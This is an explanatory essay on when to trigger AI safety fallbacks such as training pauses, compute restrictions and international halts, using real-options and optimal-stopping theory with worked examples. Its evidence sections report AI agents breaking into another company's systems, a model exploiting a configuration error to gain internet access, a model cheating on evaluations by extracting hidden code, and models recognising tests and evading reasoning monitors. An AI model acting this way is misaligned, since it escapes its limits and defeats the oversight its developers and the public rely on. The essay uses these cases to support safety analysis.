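# When to Trigger an AI Safety Fallback: The Value of Waiting and the Risk of Waiting Too Long

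## The choice between using a safety fallback now and waiting

A safety fallback is a measure with serious downsides that a company or government keeps in reserve in case its primary plan for developing artificial intelligence (AI) safely fails. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, the primary plan is usually to keep building stronger systems while testing, monitoring and securing them. The best-known fallback is a halt on training. The trigger is the observation or estimated level of risk at which the company or government has decided to use the fallback.

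In a November 2026 essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Building safely is the primary plan, stopping is the fallback, and a change of belief is the trigger. The trigger is loose because the sentence does not specify what evidence would change his mind.

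Anyone who has a fallback can use it now, or continue with the primary plan and decide again later. Economists and mathematicians have studied this kind of decision for decades, mostly for factories, stock options and statistical tests, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Three fallbacks

The smallest fallback under discussion is a developer's pause on its own training. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training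 of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. Even short interruptions are expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

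Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is harder to classify. The company moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports Amodei's statement that the step was proactive and not prompted by any security or safety risk. If so, no trigger had fired, and the delay looks more like a change to the primary plan than the use of a fallback. But it is partly conditional, since Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

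A national restriction on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, would bind every developer in a country at once. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for the United States, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. In one version, each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers with existing models and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would turn the restriction into a pause. The group also proposes a trigger called Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030.

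An international halt would also cover rival countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would take about a year to catch up, whereas an agreement between the two could provide years and potentially decades of time. However, an agreement needs the consent of at least one more government and would take longer to set up. Without preparation, it might also have to be crude, with each country temporarily shutting down most of its GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

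### Fallbacks as real options

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a real-world action at a time of one's choosing. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price within a set period. Similarly, a firm that could build a factory can pay for construction now, later, or never. Exercising an option means using it, which for a safety fallback means putting the measure into effect.

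*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected gain of $300. The firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. In that case the factory would be worth $1,650 when built, for a gain of $850. Because the chance of a price rise is 50 percent, the expected gain from waiting is $425 next year, which is worth $386 today. The firm therefore does better by waiting, even though building now is profitable.

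The difference of $86 is the option value of waiting, or what the firm gains by keeping the choice open instead of making a final decision now. Pindyck describes exercising the option as "killing" it, and he counts its lost value among the costs of building. The full cost of the factory is then $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which exceeds the $1,100 the factory is worth.

A training pause only partly fits this account. OpenAI lifted its September pause after eleven days and still has the option to pause again, though it cannot recover those eleven days. A halt that took years to negotiate, or that a government could impose only once before losing public support, would be much closer to Pindyck's example of an irreversible investment in a factory.

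A fallback option can also expire, meaning that the fallback can no longer be used or no longer works. Some options, such as patents, expire on a known date. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) describes one that doesn't, in which an innovator holds back a new product until a competitor's better version makes it worthless. The paper models such an event as having a constant chance of happening in each unit of time. AI fallbacks have no known expiry date, so they are more like the innovator's product than a patent.

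The constant chance in their model is an example of a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The lecture text *Optimal Stopping and Applications* gives the formula under the name "failure rate":

f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here f(t) is the probability density of the event at time t, and F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by then. Dividing by 1 − F(t) limits the calculation to cases where the event has not yet happened.

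The AI Futures Project offers an example of a rule that limits a hazard rate. A company would have to keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent disempowerment, below 1 percent per month. If a company right at that limit gets through eleven months without a catastrophe, its chance of causing one in the twelfth is still 1 percent. At the start of the year, its chance of causing one within the next twelve months is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4 percent.

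### Deciding when to stop

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that deals with choosing when to act based on what has been observed so far. *Knowing When to Stop* (Hill, 2009) gives the example of a hurricane that veers toward Florida, where the governor must decide when to stop watching and order an evacuation. Ordering it early may empty the coast unnecessarily, but waiting too long may leave people in the storm's path.

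Hill's simplest worked example is a dice game. A player may roll a die up to five times, can stop after any roll, and receives as many gold coins as the last roll shows. The player can find the best strategy by backward induction, which means starting with the final roll and working back. With one roll left, the player must accept the result, which is worth 3.5 coins on average. With two rolls left, the player should therefore stop if the first shows a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again, which makes the game worth 4.25 coins on average. With three rolls left, the player should stop after the first only on a 5 or 6, because a 4 is less than the 4.25 coins expected from continuing.

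The game shows why a trigger must depend on how many chances remain as well as on the current observation. A player who rolls a 4 should stop if one roll remains but continue if two remain. Similarly, two governments that agree on how dangerous today's models are could rightly set different triggers if one expects many more chances to act and the other expects few.

Optimal stopping theory also covers losses, which are the main concern in most safety decisions. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a problem from the mathematician Albert Shiryaev in which someone monitors a stream of measurements, such as a heart patient's pulse, and wants to raise an alarm soon after the pattern changes at an unknown time. An alarm before the change incurs a fixed loss, c, and an alarm after it incurs a loss equal to the time since the change. The best policy balances false alarms against delay.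 Halting AI training involves both kinds of loss, but the loss from delay may not grow steadily. In the monitoring problem, each further day of delay adds the same small loss, whereas a catastrophe from AI could do all its damage in a single day, leaving nothing for a later alarm to save.

### Two rules for acting

There are two ways to decide whether to use a fallback today, and they can give opposite answers.

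The now-or-never rule is to use the fallback if using it now is better than never using it. The holder weighs the harm the fallback would prevent against what would be lost by using it, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. This rule gives the right answer when today is the last chance to act. Pindyck's firm, for example, should build now if it cannot build next year.

The timing rule is to act now if doing so is better than the best later choice. McDonald and Siegel illustrate it with a government that plans a canal through the Everglades. Building the canal would permanently damage the ecology, while a decision to wait can be reversed at any time. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a definite margin, and in their simulations it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Applying the example to AI requires care, because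 a halt and a further training run may each have irreversible effects.

In symbols, the timing rule is:

V = max(value of acting now, expected value of waiting)

V is the value of the holder's position today, assuming the holder chooses well from now on. In safety problems, V is usually negative because every choice involves some loss, and the best choice is the one with the smallest expected loss.

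The "max" means that the holder takes the larger of the two values rather than their sum, because a fallback used today can't also be kept for later.

The value of acting now is what the fallback prevents minus what it costs, judged on today's information.

The expected value of waiting is harder to work out because it is a probability-weighted average over everything that might happen before the next decision. The lecture notes *Optimal stopping* distinguish a continuation cost, which the decision maker incurs in every period of waiting, from a stopping cost, incurred once at the end. The average also includes the value of V at the next date, because the holder will then face the same choice again. Waiting leaves open the option of never acting, which is often a poor one, but it also leaves open every later halt. Comparing a halt today only with no halt at all omits those later halts.

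Under the timing rule, acting now is sometimes the better choice. If Pindyck's factory cost $600 instead of $800, the firm would gain $500 by building today, while waiting would be worth about $477, so it should build today. Pindyck puts the dividing line at $642. Below that cost, the income the firm gives up by waiting a year outweighs the chance of avoiding a bad investment.

A disagreement within the AI Futures Project shows how the two rules can give different answers. Its members are confident that aggressive limits on AI development would be good from roughly the Automated Coder point, so none of them thinks that never acting is best. But some expect a clear benefit from starting aggressive limits immediately, while others expect little or no benefit from starting so soon. This dispute is about the timing rule, so more evidence that AI is dangerous in general would not necessarily settle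 it.

The formula is hard to apply in practice because the standard theory assumes that the decision maker knows the relevant probabilities, as the dice player does. Hill calls the case of partial information the most difficult, and AI is certainly such a case. The AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance once it automates its own research, and about how hard it is to make such systems safe. The formula cannot supply the missing numbers, but it shows which numbers matter and whether a higher value for each favors using the fallback now or waiting.

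### A running example

Suppose that halting training causes a loss of 10 but fully prevents a loss of 100 that would otherwise occur with a probability of 30 percent. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of the two losses matters.

Halting now means a certain loss of 10, while never halting means a 30 percent chance of losing 100, which is an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30. The now-or-never rule therefore favours halting. It would do so at any probability of loss above 10 percent, because at 10 percent the two expected losses are equal.

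The 30 percent is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, but it is within the range that people in the field discuss. If three companies each ran at the risk limit of 1 percent a month for a year, and their risks were independent, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 30 percent. In one illustration, the AI Futures Project uses a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed, and around 40 percent under a strict safety regime.

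The timing rule also requires the expected value of waiting, which the example so far gives too little information to calculate. Suppose that the loss cannot occur before next month, that no news arrives before then, and that the halt will cost the same and work equally well then. Waiting a month and then halting also costs 10, so both terms of the formula equal −10. The holder has no reason to prefer one date to the other, though never halting would be a mistake.

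Real decisions are not so evenly balanced. Waiting can be useful because evidence about the danger may arrive and better tools may improve the fallback. But the fallback may expire, or the harm may occur, before the holder acts. The following sections add these four factors to the example one at a time, starting with evidence.

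## What waiting is worth when it brings evidence

In the running example, waiting a month before halting gained nothing because no new evidence arrived. Suppose instead that perfect evidence arrives during the month, so the holder will know at the next decision date whether the loss of 100 is coming. There is a 30 percent chance that it is, in which case the holder halts and loses 10. Otherwise the holder carries on and loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 10 for halting today.

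Waiting saves 7, which is the 70 percent chance that a halt is unnecessary multiplied by the halt's cost of 10. Waiting does not prevent more harm, since a halt today would also prevent the loss of 100. As before, the loss cannot occur during the month, and the halt will work equally well at the end of it.

### Quasi-option value

Economists call this saving quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for irreversible development projects whose consequences become clearer with time. Henry (1974) analyzed a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average take irreversible steps too often. This holds even if the planners are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its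 average payoff, so the case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the definition in symbols:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0)

V̂(0) is the value of developing nothing today if the planner will learn the truth before the next decision, and V*(0) is the value of developing nothing today if no news will come. In the running example, V̂(0) is −3 and V*(0) is −10, so the difference is 7.

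The OECD notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Halting is the irreversible step in the running example, because the holder cannot recover the 10. Further training may be irreversible too, and if it is, the same reasoning counts in favor of halting.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct another economist, who had confused quasi-option value with the whole net benefit of leaving land undeveloped, which can be negative. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) says an investor should commit only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the running example, even perfect evidence would not justify waiting a month if the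 delay itself cost 8.

### When a test is good enough to wait for

Real tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Suppose that during the month the holder can run a test that catches 80 percent of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there is no danger. The chance of an alarm is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. After an alarm, the probability of danger is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77 percent, so the holder halts. After a quiet result it is 0.06 / 0.69, or about 8.7 percent. Halting makes sense only above 10 percent, so the holder carries on and accepts the remaining risk. The expected loss is:

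0.31 × 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 9.1

The test is therefore worth 0.9, while perfect evidence would be worth 7. Most of the expected loss of 9.1 comes from the 6 percent chance that the danger is real and the test misses it.

If the test catches only 70 percent of dangers, the probability of danger after a quiet result is 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5 percent. Carrying on would then have an expected loss of 12.5, more than the loss from halting. The holder should halt whatever the result, so waiting for the test has no value.

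| Dangers caught | False alarms | Chance of danger after a quiet result | Expected loss if the holder halts only after an alarm | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 8.7% | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 11.8 | 0 |

In this example, waiting for the test is better than halting immediately only if the test detects more than about 76.7 percent of dangers. False alarms matter much less. Eliminating them from a test that detects 80 percent of dangers would lower the expected loss only from 9.1 to 8.4, because the loss from an unnecessary halt is a tenth of the loss from a missed danger.

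The value of a test also depends on what the holder believed beforehand. A second holder, who puts the initial probability of danger at 5 percent, would carry on without a test, with an expected loss of 5. For this holder the 70 percent test is useful, because an alarm would raise the probability of danger to about 27 percent and prompt a halt. The test reduces the expected loss to 2.8. Two people can therefore agree on how accurate a test is and still disagree about whether to wait for it.

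Evidence has value only if it arrives before the decision and at least one possible result would change the choice. The fallback must also still be usable, since a warning does not help a government that can no longer impose a halt.

### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling up

So far the evidence has come with time. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. A company that wants to know whether there is oil off the California coast has to drill exploratory wells, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a region's plants without anyone clearing the land. The case for some development is stronger when only development is informative, but a small amount may be enough, because a few wells may reveal nearly everything.

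AI involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can learn more about an existing model by studying it for longer, but nobody can test a stronger model until someone has trained it.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines what follows if regulators learn only from real-world use. His model has two periods. In each period, full adoption of AI brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so the regulator learns nothing without adoption and is certain to find out whether AI is harmful under full adoption.

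If the regulator can withdraw the technology after bad news, full adoption has an expected payoff of:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if no harm appears, discounted by a factor δ because it comes later.

Suppose b is 10, d is 40, μ is 30 percent and δ is 0.9. The expected loss in the first period is then 2, so a regulator who could learn nothing should refuse adoption. But the second period adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, which makes adoption worth 4.3 overall. In general, adoption pays if μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), which is about 39 percent here, compared with 25 percent without learning. The January 2024 manuscript by Gans has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula implies a plus.

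Gans contrasts his assumption with "lab learning", in which evidence accumulates whether or not anyone adopts the technology. He attributes the lab-learning assumption to Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), which concludes that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. With lab learning and reversible adoption, the prospect of evidence gives the regulator no extra reason to adopt early.

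The argument for early adoption works best for harms that a regulator can notice and then stop. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he distinguishes from catastrophic risks. Full adoption is a bad way to learn about a risk if its first clear sign could be a catastrophe. When adoption is irreversible, Gans instead concludes that a regulator who expects AI to be beneficial should be more cautious at first.

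### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. A technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. At each date a firm chooses the technology's level, or how far it has scaled up development or deployment, and it can never reduce that level. Raising the level produces information, and so does letting time pass at the same level. The two can interact, for example when a side effect of a high level becomes visible only after enough time has passed, or when new findings change how people interpret older ones.

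A higher level of the technology increases society's gains if the technology is good and its losses if it is bad. The firm's payoff is an increasing convex function of society's, which makes the firm more willing to gamble than society is. The firm might, for example, capture an outsized share of the gains or escape part of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know what else the firm has learned or exactly how its preferences differ from society's.

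The regulator can choose among taxes, subsidies and outright limits. One such limit, an adaptive speed limit, caps the technology's level at each date. The cap stays the same or rises depending on what the regulator has learned by then. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may go up to the cap without penalty or stay below it. A cap that stays at the technology's current level in effect halts further scaling, so this policy can result in a pause.

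Theorem 1 states that no other policy guarantees the regulator a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might be learning, or across all those ways combined with all firm preferences of the assumed kind. The proof begins with a firm that has no private information. The regulator cannot do better against such a firm than its own preferred path, so this case sets an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that the speed limit never does worse than this bound. If a better-informed firm stays below the cap, its information must make restraint attractive even to a firm that is keener than society to scale up. Society is then at least as well off as it would be at the cap.

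Theorem 2 shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and optimal in the worst case over learning and preferences. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some replacement would be at least as good in every case it considers possible and better in some. The regulator therefore does not have to bind itself to the policy in advance.

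These results describe the form of a policy, but the height of the cap depends on the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who starts with a badly mistaken probability of danger will set a badly mistaken cap. The theorems also assume a single firm that is never more cautious than society, and a regulator who can observe the technology's level and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them.

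They also discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In hindsight, they think the call was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. They made that judgment in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also relies on how things turned out, which is limited evidence of how risky continued scaling looked in 2023.

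### What a halt does to the flow of evidence

A halt can cut off the evidence that would show whether it is necessary, and how much it cuts off depends on its design. During the September pause, OpenAI kept learning about its existing models through break-out exercises. The AI Futures Project's compute restriction would also preserve much of the evidence, because customer use and safety research would continue, whereas a shutdown of most GPUs would stop both. Any complete halt on training, however, prevents direct tests of models stronger than those that already exist.

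This matters most for a temporary halt. A pause gives researchers a chance to collect useful evidence at the current level of danger if that evidence comes with time. If it comes only from scaling up, the holder will bear the drawbacks of the delay, then return with the same 30 percent estimate and face the same choice.

Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while the damage can still be limited. Fisher and Hanemann's point about exploratory wells supports this approach when a small experiment reveals most of what a large one would. The approach is less suited to dangers that appear only in the most capable models, because testing for them requires training such a model. Containment may also fail, as it did at OpenAI in September.

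### How good the present evidence is

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the most widely cited measures of what they can do. This measure, a model's 50 percent time horizon, is how long a human expert would need to complete tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR gives models and people the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's success to task length. On the original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

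The trend is clearer than the position of any one model. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also warns against long extrapolations. Changing a single assumption about future growth, on which there is little data, can move the AI Futures Project's date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Anyone who plans to halt at Automated Coder therefore cannot tell from present data whether many decision dates remain or only a few.

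A 50 percent success rate is also a poor guide to rare failures or to work that demands high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

By mid-2026 the strongest models were too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures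 robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on those requiring judgment, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

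Errors can also make a trigger fire too early. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's chart would tend to have this problem. In the running example, firing too early is less harmful than firing too late, but it still causes a premature halt.

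METR's investigation of Anthropic produced evidence that changed people's minds, but it did not clearly settle whether the company had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic defines that threshold as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August it reported that it did not believe its models had reached it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the threshold well inside the range. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

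thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the result surprised many forecasters, including METR's own team, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the relevant models were also unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so tests of public models could not have provided the same evidence.

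Such evidence can also arrive too late. A standard time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR does not evaluate every major release. A holder who decides once a month could use an evaluation of that length, but an 11-week investigation would not finish before the next two decisions. An investigation that long would also have been too slow to inform OpenAI's decision to end its 11-day pause.

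A more basic problem is that models may recognize tests and behave better during them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety report it publishes with a model), which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior as a result, but even a small effect could matter. Suppose dangerous models hide in one in 24 of the cases where the 80 percent test would otherwise have caught them. The test's detection rate would fall to 76.7 percent, and it would lose all its value in the running example.

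In its June evaluation, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. METR found the model's visible cheating and concealment partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried and have reason to raise the estimated danger, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to rule out such learned avoidance with ordinary testing before release, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

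## Irreversible harm and irreversible restraint

In the running example so far, only the halt has been irreversible, and the harm could not begin during the month of waiting. But if the holder can instead lift a halt early and avoid most of the losses from it, while a missed chance to halt leads to permanent harm, then under the same theory, it can be better to halt first and collect the evidence afterward.

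### Two irreversibilities in pollution policy

A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its exhaust can't recover the money if the pollution later proves harmless. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, even after radical cuts in emissions. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that sunk costs, such as the money spent on scrubbers, are a reason to delay a policy until more is known. He also points out that lasting damage is a reason to adopt it early, because that prevents harm that can't be reversed later.

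In his numerical example, a government can pay $2 billion at any time to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year permanently. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year today, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant decays each year. The harm per ton changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the policy would prevent harm worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion if the choice were now or never. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government does better by waiting. It should act when the harm reaches $32 per ton a year, twice the $16 at which the policy would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

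The trigger falls if the pollutant lasts longer. Pindyck's formula gives $48 with 5 percent decay and about $21, just above today's harm, with no decay. In this simple version, the trigger differs only because a ton that lasts longer does more total harm. Uncertainty still doubles the trigger in each case, so lasting damage justifies adopting the policy sooner, but there is still a reason to wait.

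*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the same tension. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage is irreversible, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. In an earlier Kolstad model, which Pindyck summarizes, faster learning justifies lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk cost, but can justify either lower or higher emissions if part of the cost is sunk. Sims, another economist, counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as economic irreversibility, and writes that it is often stronger than the irreversibility of environmental damage.

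### When better evidence ahead favors less restraint

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that, in all-or-nothing choices, anyone who expects better evidence should keep more options open. Later information is useful only to someone who hasn't yet taken a step that fixes everything afterward, so the prospect of it can strengthen the case for waiting but not weaken it. Epstein found the same for a planner who can pave any share of a region's farmland to build highways. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now.

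But the rule fails in some other cases. Spending money is irreversible in the same sense as paving, because the money is gone afterward. Yet a saver who expects better information later will also make better use of the money that remains, so they may need to save less and may reasonably spend more today.

Epstein's theorem gives conditions under which the prospect of better evidence makes the best step today smaller or larger. Let x be the size of today's step, p the probabilities that the decision maker will hold after the news arrives, and J(x, p) the best payoff then available. Better evidence spreads the possible values of p further apart, toward certainty one way or the other. If the slope of J with respect to x is concave in p, this spreading lowers the average benefit of a slightly larger step, so the best x is smaller. If the slope is convex, the best x is larger. If it is neither,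 better evidence can raise or lower the best x.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so economists could not use his analysis to show that the prospect of better climate science justified larger emission cuts now. Times Higher Education reported the Ulphs' more controversial claim that increasing emissions might even be beneficial.

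*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) contrasts two strategies, "learn then act" and "act then learn". Waiting for science lets society match its sacrifices to the actual danger, but exposes it to a larger risk in the meantime. In the paper's model of a product whose toxic effects accumulate, the prospect of better science justifies consuming less now only if people's prudence (their tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

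Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the prospect of learning favors flexibility in most cases, and that the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a sufficient condition for the effect that is easier to apply than Epstein's. The condition is that information is worth more to a decision maker with more flexibility.

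Deciding whether to halt AI training is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, while deciding how fast to train resembles choosing how much to emit. A developer that expects much better safety tests next year might reasonably train somewhat faster today, provided that it could still stop in time after a bad result. If it could not, the tests would be of little use.

### The case for delaying AI legislation

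In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies real options analysis to AI law. He argues that when lawmakers see technology outpacing the law, they should often hold their authority in reserve until they know where problems arise. Passing a law early uses up some of that flexibility, and Rinehart wants lawmakers to count the loss among the law's drawbacks.

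He does not think waiting leaves the public unprotected. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and points to existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He concedes that waiting has a drawback, since companies want clear rules that reduce their legal risk. But he thinks badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off than having no new laws would.

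Rinehart's argument is about timing, so someone who accepts it could still support a strict AI law next year. Adam Thierer, by contrast, wants government to do little more than enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, according to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*.

The argument depends on laws being hard to undo. If lawmakers could repeal a mistaken law next month with no harm done, they would have little reason to delay passing it. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* offers some support for this assumption with the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law on environmental reviews that took effect in 1970. It argues that the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning, yet reform efforts are recent.

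Rinehart's case for waiting also depends on lawmakers being able to act later, before anything irreparable happens. That is plausible for many consumer harms, because a regulator can order a company to withdraw a faulty product and compensate its customers, but it is much less plausible for the largest risks. Rinehart writes that for existential risk "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if enough time remains to prevent the damage. Similarly, in a recall, a company can shut down a model on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies that users have already downloaded.

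The political obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal can also make a good one slow to pass, so they are a reason both for and against waiting. A legislature that needs two years to act must start well before the evidence is complete if it wants a law in force when the danger arrives.

### The case for adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that evidence arrives with time, but they give nearly the opposite advice. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster by turning out to have seriously harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random date with a constant hazard rate. Sectors still using the old technology then suffer no damage. Sectors that have switched go back if they can, but each has a fixed chance of being unable to. Their example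 is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even once it is clear that they harm learning.

A planner acting for society as a whole should move a sector to the new technology when:

extra output now > μλη × loss if the sector cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is its hazard rate if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so the planner lets more sectors adopt the new one, starting with those that would suffer the least damage.

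Their quantitative example starts with the two technologies at equal quality. The old one improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. The initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years.

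If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years, partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it.

Adoption starts slowly because the new technology is at first no better than the old one, so the planner loses little by waiting, and because the planner becomes confident only gradually. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the estimated probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent. In the 2.6 percent case, only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched by then under the formula, compared with 29 percent after 30 years. Adoption speeds up because expected damage is proportional to μ, so each time μ halves, the planner can accept sectors with roughly twice as much potential damage.

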